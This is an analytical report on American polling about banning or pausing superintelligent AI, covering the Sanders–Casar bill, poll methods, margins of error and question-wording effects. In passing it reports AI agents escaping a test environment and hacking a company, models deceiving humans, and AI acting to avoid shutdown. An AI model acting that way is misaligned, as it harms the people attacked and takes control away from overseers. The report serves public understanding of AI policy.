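# Public opinion on banning superintelligence, and whether constituent pressure and industry lobbying change how lawmakers act on AI

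## What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit, and how public opinion can reach a lawmaker

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with a 2014 book of that title, and several large AI companies have since said they aim to build such a system. Critics fear that people could not control it. Their argument has moved from academic books to open letters and, in 2026, to a bill in the US Congress that would make building superintelligence a crime. Pollsters have asked Americans whether they want it stopped, and majorities have said yes to some wordings of the question. Whether this opinion changes how legislators vote depends partly on which policy the public is said to support.

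### Ban, pause and standards

A permanent ban forbids the development of superintelligence with no end date or exit clause, though a later Congress could still repeal it. A conditional ban forbids development until specified conditions are met. A pause temporarily halts work on AI systems above some level of capability, usually systems that companies are building now and that are well short of superintelligence. Mandatory standards let development continue under legally required safety and security measures. Sen. Josh Hawley's US Senate bill of September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), falls under mandatory standards because it would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI.

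A person can want one of these and reject the rest without contradiction. Someone who thinks current models are harmless may favour a permanent ban on superintelligence but see no reason for a pause. Someone else may want a pause so that development can resume later under good rules.

The best-known call for a conditional ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble sets a high bar for superintelligence, defining it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

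The signatories came from groups that rarely sign the same statement. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They also included Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A one-sentence statement can attract such broad support more easily than a statute can. The Statement is unusual in making public opinion one of the terms of the policy, but "buy-in" could mean a referendum, an act of Congress or a series of favourable polls. It also does not say who would judge whether scientists agree.

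### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had to settle details that the Statement left open. Their definition of superintelligence has two parts, and the first changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September 2026, applied the term to systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, required the system to exceed human performance "across most domains". The earlier wording would have covered a system that only equalled people over a wide range of work, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence.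 The later wording is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, though still looser than the Statement's "essentially all".

The second part covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it has general intelligence. The sponsors count overthrowing the federal government as an example.

Besides the permanent ban, the bill includes a pause on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the bill's text and section-by-section summary, describes the pause as covering systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. That threshold is low by 2026 standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice as many operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial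 Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Because there is no fixed end date, a president or a Congress that disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifetime, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to the same end.

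It is less clear how far below superintelligence the outright ban extends. Casar told reporters that it also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's list of these included the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan, working from the summary, presented self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If such traits are prohibited rather than monitored, the ban could cover some existing models, since researchers have already documented deceptive behaviour in them.

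Individuals who break or evade the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, described this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

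A voter who tells a pollster she supports the Act might therefore be endorsing the permanent ban, the pause, the licensing regime, the prison terms or some mixture. A "no" is just as hard to interpret. The meaning of "superintelligence" is also unsettled. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that US government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* that he seemed unaware the word already had a specific meaning. Respondents who adopted his usage could take a question about superintelligence as a question about AI in general.

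### Where the Act stands in Congress

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. MeriTalk gave the earlier date for its introduction, but on that day the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred to "forthcoming legislation", and Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), noted that the full text was not yet out. The release of 23 September describes the two lawmakers as introducing the bill "today".

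Roll Call still described the proposal as "as-yet unnumbered" on the 23rd. A bill normally receives a number when a member files it, and is then referred to committee. Sanders' earlier bill to halt the building of data centres, whose findings cite the Statement on Superintelligence, followed this process. Its official text, the US Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), shows that it was filed on 25 March and referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Press coverage of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act up to early December 2026 mentioned no number, no cosponsors beyond the two authors and no committee action. Reporters often omit such details, so the congressional record may show more.

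The bill has little time left to pass, because unpassed bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the Congress that starts in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some people in the industry backed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a Google DeepMind engineer who stressed that he spoke for himself. Not all groups that share the sponsors' worry supported the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy organisation, praised the two sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

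### Routes from opinion to a vote

In a Senate speech in December, Sanders told his colleagues that Congress "must start listening to the American people" and stand up to the AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. He called recent votes against data centres "an unmistakable message", as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. But a vote against a local data centre may reflect worry about electricity bills, and is little evidence of opinion on superintelligence. Even if the public does want a ban, members of Congress still have to hear about it.

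The most direct way for voters to act on their opinion is to replace the legislator. Showing that this has happened would require a seat where the new member votes differently on AI from the old one, and evidence that AI mattered to the voters who switched. Roll calls can show the first. The second is much harder to establish because party and the economy decide most contests, and voters can give an issue little weight relative to others (low salience) even when a large majority agrees on it. Comparing districts where a candidate who favours restrictions barely won with districts where a similar candidate barely lost would show how much it matters who wins, but not why people voted as they did.

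A sitting legislator may also change position before the next election because she is concerned about it. If so, we would see the same legislator change position after opinion in her district changed. The effect should be stronger in members who face voters soon and weaker in those about to retire. The Senate allows this comparison because only about a third of its seats come up every two years. But it can be hard to tell whether a legislator is responding to her constituents, because the same news can influence both separately. In July 2026, for example, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If support for a ban rose that summer and a senator came out for one, she may have been responding to the polls or directly to the hack.

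Constituents can also contact a lawmaker directly through calls, letters, emails and visits. These contacts can be counted, but comparing the counts with the lawmaker's votes is misleading, because people call more when an issue is already advancing, and campaigners steer them towards legislators who seem persuadable. A field experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which legislators receive extra contact. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, is then due to the contact.

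Organised groups such as unions, church networks and advocacy organisations can also carry public opinion to a lawmaker, but only the opinion of the people they have organised. They can tell a legislator what their members think, generate calls and promise endorsements. Companies and trade associations use many of the same techniques, and add lobbying, the paid effort to influence officials directly, for aims the public may not share. It would be evidence of group influence if legislators with similar districts and views acted differently depending on which groups had tried to persuade them. Donations to legislators who voted a group's way prove little by themselves, since groups tend to support politicians who already agree with them.

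### Agreement is weaker evidence than change

Political scientists distinguish congruence from responsiveness. Congruence means that a legislator's vote matches majority opinion among constituents, whatever the cause. Responsiveness means that a legislator acts differently because constituents' opinion or contact changed.

Suppose 60% of people in a district favour banning superintelligence, and their representative votes for a ban. Her vote is congruent, meaning that it matches majority opinion. But if she formed her view by reading AI researchers, and would have voted the same way with 40% support, she was not responding to her constituents. In another district, support rises from 25% to 40% after a local campaign, and a representative who had opposed every restriction on AI switches sides because of that rise. He has responded to his constituents, even though his vote goes against what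 most of them want.

Sanders is a real example of this difficulty. His office justified the Act in September by citing AI systems that had escaped control and safety promises the companies had not kept. Even if a poll found that most Vermonters agreed with him, it would show congruence between his position and theirs, but not whether their opinion influenced the bill.

### How to read a poll

Two polls can get different results solely because they surveyed different groups. A sample of adults represents everyone aged 18 or over, including people who cannot or do not vote. A sample of registered voters leaves out those not on the rolls. Likely voters are the respondents a pollster expects to vote, based on their stated intentions, their voting history or both, and each firm sets its own criteria. Adults are the right group for a claim about what "Americans" want, but likely voters matter most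 to a legislator worried about re-election.

How the pollster found these people matters as much. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, for instance because the firm draws home addresses at random. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up for online surveys, usually for small rewards. The firm then sets quotas and weights the answers until the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, education and past vote. This can work well, but it assumes that volunteers think like non-volunteers with the same traits, and pollsters have little to check that against on a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

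The margin of error measures one thing, the chance variation that comes from asking some people instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is widest at p = 0.5, the value pollsters normally use. With 1,007 respondents, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007), or about 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster reports ±4.2 points instead, the extra width comes from the survey's design, mostly from weighting. The average becomes less stable when some respondents count for two or three people and others for half a person. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect, the square of the ratio between the two margins. Here the design effect is (4.2 / 3.1)², or about 1.8, so the poll is as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 550 people.

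If two such polls, each with a margin of error of ±4.2 points, put support for a ban at 50% and then at 55%, the margin on the change is about 5.9 points, so the rise could be noise. A subgroup of 250 Republicans within the poll would have a margin of about 8 points if weighting affected them to the same degree. The formula has no strict justification for an opt-in sample, and a margin quoted for one depends on the pollster's model being right. Neither kind of margin covers error from question wording.

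A national poll is also little guide to the views of a legislator's own constituents. The House has 435 districts, so a poll of 1,007 Americans includes, on average, between two and three people from each.

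## Opinion polls on a ban, a pause or a slowdown

At least a dozen polling organisations asked Americans about advanced AI between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. In some polls about two-thirds of respondents backed some kind of halt, and in others fewer than a third did. The questions differed in what would be halted, for how long, and which alternatives they offered, so there is no single figure for how many Americans want a ban.

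### Who ran the polls

Some of the organisations behind the polls have a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, released a survey on the same subject that month. The institute summarised the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that did the fieldwork, gave the details in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette polled voters again a year later. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the Sanders–Casar proposal within a week of its announcement. Common Dreams published the result but not the exact question. Sponsors usually have a say in the questions and in which answers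 to publish, although their interest does not make the counts wrong.

The other main polls come from news organisations and universities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll on the pace of AI by the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut released two polls under almost the same title, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in September. Politico hired Public First, a London research firm (not the US political group of the same name), for a poll that The Blaze reported in *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). CBS News published its own poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

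AP-NORC drew its respondents from a probability panel, and Quinnipiac's interviewers dialled random telephone numbers in March. Bryson Gillette reached people in 2025 by text message and through an online panel. It describes them as randomly selected and gives a margin of error of ±2.2 points, the margin for a simple random sample of 2,000 with no allowance for weighting. AP-NORC surveyed slightly more people but reported ±2.9 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9. With the same design effect, Bryson Gillette's margin would be about ±3 points.

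| Asked about | Pollster | Sample and date | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Quinnipiac | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March 2026 | "How concerned are you about AI?" | 80% very or somewhat concerned, 18% not |
| Worry | Quinnipiac | Adults, released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 25% not |
| Worry | Public First for Politico, via The Blaze | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% moderate risk or higher |
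| Speed | AP-NORC, via Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Speed | CBS News | Americans, published 18 September 2026 | What should happen to AI development | Preference for slowing it, not stopping it |
| Pause | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until there is proof of safety | 64% support |
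| Pause | Public First for Politico, via The Blaze | As above | Pause or continue development | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Pause | Quinnipiac | As above | Four options for what AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Conditional ban | Future of Life Institute | As above | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% never, or not until there is proof of safety and control |
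| Permanent ban | Bryson Gillette | The same survey | The same question | 30% never |
| Permanent ban with a pause | Data for Progress, via Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters, released 9 September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar proposal | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Companies building superintelligence | Bryson Gillette, via Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, end of September 2026 | Support or oppose | 58% oppose |

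### Worry about human survival

The share of Americans who fear for human survival depends on whether pollsters count milder concern. In September, Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten it. In the Politico poll, 26% saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 17% thought it almost certain, for the total of 63% reported in headlines. Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37%, close to the 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which appears in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These two polls came from different firms and used different questions and samples, but in both about a third of adults were seriously worried. In the Quinnipiac and Politico polls, a further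 quarter to a third had a milder concern.

The 17% who think destruction almost certain are hard to take at face value. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic whose warning was in the news just before the Politico poll, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%, according to Common Dreams. It would be surprising if one in six Americans were really much more pessimistic than he is. Some may have picked the top answer to show how much they dislike AI.

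More people agree with statements that commit them to very little. In October, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group for strong AI rules, polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Between 60% and 65% in each state agreed with the weak claim that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. Similar worry was already common in May 2023, when Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation.

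More people worry about other dangers than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, while extinction drew the smallest share of the risks reported. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The usual case for banning superintelligence rests on the danger from autonomous AI, but many of the people who call AI dangerous are thinking of fraud, weapons or surveillance.

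People also see reasons to build the technology. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette reported that 67% in the same survey called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it. At least 33% of respondents must have said both.

### Speed

An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow (Associated Press, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times). Other national polls had similar results. In February, 63% said AI was developing too fast, 19% were content with the pace and 16% were unsure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). A YouGov poll for the Economist also found 63% in late July. About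 6 in 10 registered voters agreed in a Fox News poll, though Fox asked about the use of AI, not its development (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports the lowest figure, from a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

These answers don't show what people want the government to do. A parent who thinks schools are adopting chatbots too quickly and a researcher who fears extinction can both tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Asking about caution in general also reveals little, because few people would reject a "careful" approach. When Fox asked registered voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 preferred the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters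 say go slow on AI development*).

Quinnipiac asked a more useful question because it mentioned a drawback. It found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Opponents of a slowdown warn most about losing ground to China, but this seems to concern the public less than it concerns politicians. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim for the government, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. However, AP-NORC had people rate each aim separately and did not ask how much of a lead over China they would give up for more control.

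### A pause

Support for a pause ranges from 30% to 64% across three polls. The highest figure comes from a Future of Life Institute poll, in which respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI separately and could support as many as they liked. In that poll, 64% supported an immediate pause until there was proof of safety and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. The two positions can be compatible, since a person can want a pause first and tight rules afterwards. But the ratings don't show which one respondents would choose if Congress would pass only one.

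Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing. Pausing won by 48% to 31%, well outside the margin of error, but 22% did not know. Quinnipiac gave adults four options for what AI companies should do, including slowing down, which 47% chose. Another 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and at most 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News similarly found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

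A likely reason for the gap is that many people who approve of a pause when it is the only restraint offered prefer a slowdown when that is also an option. The condition for resuming work does not explain the gap, because fewer people chose a pause "until safety can be evaluated" than one until safety is proven, even though a company could meet the weaker condition by submitting to tests. The three polls also differed in dates, samples and wording, so they cannot show how many people would switch. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, likely voters who were forced to choose also preferred the milder measure, required safeguards, to a ban.

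### Conditional and permanent bans

The Future of Life Institute survey is the only one of these polls that separates a conditional ban from a permanent one. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI systems. They also read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build such systems, that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that proponents promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

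When asked how this technology should be developed, 64% gave one of the two restrictive answers. 30% said it should never be developed, which leaves about 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette reported that another 16% were content with normal business processes or with development as fast as possible, with only 5% choosing the latter. The rest held positions in between or were unsure.

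The same people answered a parallel question about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. For this, 17% said never and 40% said not until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The total for these two answers was only 7 points higher for superhuman AI (64%, up from 57%), but the share who said never was 13 points higher. People seem more likely to doubt that any proof of safety would be enough when the AI is more capable.

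The 64% is a majority for the kind of conditional ban that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, because everyone in it would forbid development today. This majority would split if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely. If the 30% held to their answer, the public "buy-in" that the Statement also requires could not exceed 70%.

Data for Progress reported much higher support, 68% to 25% among likely voters, for a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. This doesn't establish that support for a permanent ban more than doubled in a year, because these voters could only accept or reject the two measures together. Someone who preferred a conditional ban could say yes because the package was better than nothing, and many of the 34% in the earlier survey probably fit that description. The earlier survey also polled all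 adults rather than likely voters.

In a September 2026 survey by Bryson Gillette, 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, Mousicos reported. The firm defined this as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is at least 3 points, so a majority against building it is reasonably secure. But the survey did not ask about the law. Voters who oppose companies building superintelligence do not necessarily want it made a crime, and a few might accept it from a government laboratory.

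The form of the question appears to affect support at least as much as the severity of the measure. Support is higher when people approve or reject one proposal than when they choose between it and something milder. For example, 68% backed a bill containing both a permanent ban and a pause, but within a week only 48% chose a pause in the Politico poll, even though the bill was stricter.

YouGov polled adults in Britain in January 2025 for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants superintelligence prohibited. The poll found that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The 60% is close to what American pollsters get when they ask about a single proposal, and twice the share of Americans who chose "never" from a list.

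Most Americans do not expect a ban. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 67% thought superhuman AI would be developed, and 23% thought either the government or the limits of the technology would prevent it.

### Differences by party, sex, age and knowledge

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans on almost every question, but the size of the gap varies. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of AI increasing economic inequality. The gaps on regulation, pace and human survival are smaller. The regulation question in the table below comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

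| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
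| Pause AI development (Politico, September 2026; by 2024 presidential vote) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, July 2026) | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Support the Sanders–Casar proposal (Data for Progress, September 2026) | 72% | 63% | 9 |

The narrowest gap in the table is on a bill by two of the most left-wing members of Congress, which is surprising if respondents knew whose bill it was. Independents and third-party voters, at 70%, were also close to the Democrats. President Trump rejected a ban that month because he wants America to lead in AI, The Blaze reported. If Republican voters come to see the ban as a Sanders policy that Trump opposes, the 63% may fall. Asked to choose between pausing and continuing, Trump's 2024 voters were already almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%, while voters on the left preferred a pause by two to one.

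The undecided respondents in the Politico poll were mostly people outside both political camps. Only 16% of voters on the right and 13% on the left had no view on a pause, compared with 22% of all adults. The share must have been much higher among those who backed another candidate or did not vote, and they matter less to a legislator counting votes. The same share of each camp, 17%, chose the most pessimistic answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

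Women are more cautious than men in every poll that gives a breakdown. In March, Quinnipiac found that 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. Bryson Gillette reports only the share of men and women in each opinion group, so the rates for each sex have to be estimated. Women made up 55% of the 64% of respondents who wanted superhuman AI held back, and men made up 66% of the 16% who were happy for it to go ahead. If women are 51% of adults, about 69% of women and 59% of men wanted it held back, while about one woman in ten and one man in five would let it proceed.

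The pattern by age is less consistent. Older people were more restrictive in the Future of Life Institute survey, where 45% of those who wanted to hold back superhuman AI were 55 or over and 39% of those willing to proceed were under 35. Fox also found that people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC found the reverse in September 2026, with more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. Young people use AI more and worry more about jobs, and they may have become more negative about it during 2026, but no firm has published enough repeated results by age on the pace of AI to tell.

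In the Future of Life Institute survey, 72% of people with a high AI knowledge score wanted superhuman AI held back, compared with 49% of those with a low score. The score is flawed, though, because Bryson Gillette based it on what people thought current AI can do, and the correct answers included that it can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. A person who has read about AI's dangers does well on such a test. When people rated their own knowledge instead, those happy to proceed were unusually likely to claim advanced or expert knowledge. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans who felt they knew a great deal about AI were both the most likely to be very concerned (50%) and the most likely to be very excited (12%). Familiarity may strengthen people's views more than it pushes them in one direction.

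### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September researchers from several leading companies warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Few pollsters asked the same question before and after these events, so there is little evidence on whether they changed public opinion.

The best series is from Quinnipiac, which asked in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% to 55%, then fell to 53%. If each poll has the March survey's margin of ±3.3 points, the margin on a change between two polls is about 4.7 points, so the 11-point rise is real but the later 2-point fall could be noise. By this measure, Americans had turned against AI before the hack and the warnings, and turned no further afterwards. Worry about jobs may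 have contributed more than worry about human survival, since the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026.

Answers to YouGov's question on the pace of AI also show no sign of a summer rise. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% said AI was moving too fast in mid-May. YouGov (2026) found 65% around 1 June and 63% on 25–27 July, late in the month of the hack. Between the last two polls, the share fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 6 among independents, but swings like that in small subgroups are often noise.

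The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice, from mid-February to mid-March and from mid-June to 19 July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%. Neither change was statistically significant. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a large shift. The second round ended before most of the reaction to the summer's incidents and before the September warnings.

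Gallup has asked since 2023 whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% trusted them a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the 2023 and 2024 levels (Gallup, 2026). The share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in September 2026, according to an Associated Press poll reported by Common Dreams.

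General attitudes to AI barely changed between spring and September 2026, although they had become much more negative in the year before. Support for a ban or a pause may still have grown, since someone who already expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life in March could have decided after the hack that companies should stop building more powerful systems. None of the polls above asked the same ban or pause question before and after the summer. The two with the most similar wording found 64% support for a pause in 2025 (Future of Life Institute) and 48% in September 2026 (Politico), but they are not directly comparable because only Politico made people choose between pausing and continuing. The Data for Progress result came out a day after the first of the September resignations, so most of its respondents had probably answered before they could have heard about that resignation.

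## Tests of how question wording changes support for a ban

In a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, a US non-profit that polls on AI to inform policymakers, likely voters' support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depended on the alternative offered. They chose the ban over one alternative by 63% to 17%, but rejected a nearly identical ban in favor of another by 66% to 21%.

### Three policies, two at a time

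The AI Policy Institute described three policies to 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and had them choose between two at a time (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "no regulation", companies that make AI models would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, with guardrails to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Under the "ban", it would be illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", until further research proved such systems safe.

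| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |
| Standards or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |

These answers are consistent if most people like standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 20 rank the ban first, then standards, then no regulation. Another 45 rank standards first, then the ban, then no regulation. A further 25 rank standards first, then no regulation, then the ban, and the last 10 rank no regulation first, then standards, then the ban. Without any voter changing preferences, the ban beats no regulation by 65 to 35 but loses to standards by 80 to 20.

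Asking people whether they support or oppose a ban works much like asking them to choose between a ban and no regulation. Respondents have to compare the ban with whatever they think will happen otherwise, and if they believe nobody is regulating AI, almost any restraint will look better.

The institute concludes that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". This is probably right for many voters, but if they only wanted some form of regulation, the ban should have done as well against no regulation as standards did. It did 15 points worse, with a larger drop among Republicans (21 points) than among Democrats (9 points). The parties agree much more about standards than about a ban, where the gap between them is 17 points. The institute's report calls partisan differences "negligible" and names export controls, at 11 points,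 as the widest gap in the study, but its own toplines contradict this.

All 1,007 respondents apparently answered all three pairings, although the institute's report mentions split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample see different wordings. The toplines list a smaller number of respondents beside questions that only some people answered, such as 823 for the choice of candidate in 2024, and they list no such number beside the pairings. If everyone did answer all three, at least 42% of voters picked the ban over no regulation but not over standards, including at least 29% who picked standards over the ban.

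Because the survey asked every voter all the questions, earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. If the survey followed the printed order, voters had already read about the standards before choosing between the ban and no regulation, so some may have picked the ban as the remaining option closest to the standards. The option printed second also won in all ten of the survey's choices between approaches, and the institute does not state whether it varied the order of the options, as the Pew Research Center (2026) does for some of its questions. Option order is very unlikely to explain a 42-point drop, but it could matter where the result is closer.

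The institute ran a similar comparison on data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred to keep new data centres out of their community and 21% would allow them. When the data centre came with AI safety, security and transparency rules, and help for displaced workers, 38% wanted to keep it out and 47% would accept it. Support for the ban fell 19 points, less than half the drop in support for a ban on more powerful AI. These rules don't address noise or electricity bills, which may be what many opponents object to.

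### How 68%, 82% and 21% can all be true

Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll in which 68% backed the Sanders–Casar proposal. That seems hard to reconcile with the 21% who preferred a ban to standards. The difference looks even stranger given that 82% in the institute's survey agreed that developers should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it.

| Poll | What would stop | Until when | Alternative offered | Result |
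|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September | Advanced AI for a time, superintelligence for good | Pause ends once a regulator has set rules; the ban has no end | None | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June | AI smarter than humans | Companies can demonstrate control | None | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June | All AI more powerful than today's | Research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
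| AI Policy Institute, June | All AI more powerful than today's | Research proves it safe | Mandatory standards | 66% to 21% against the ban |

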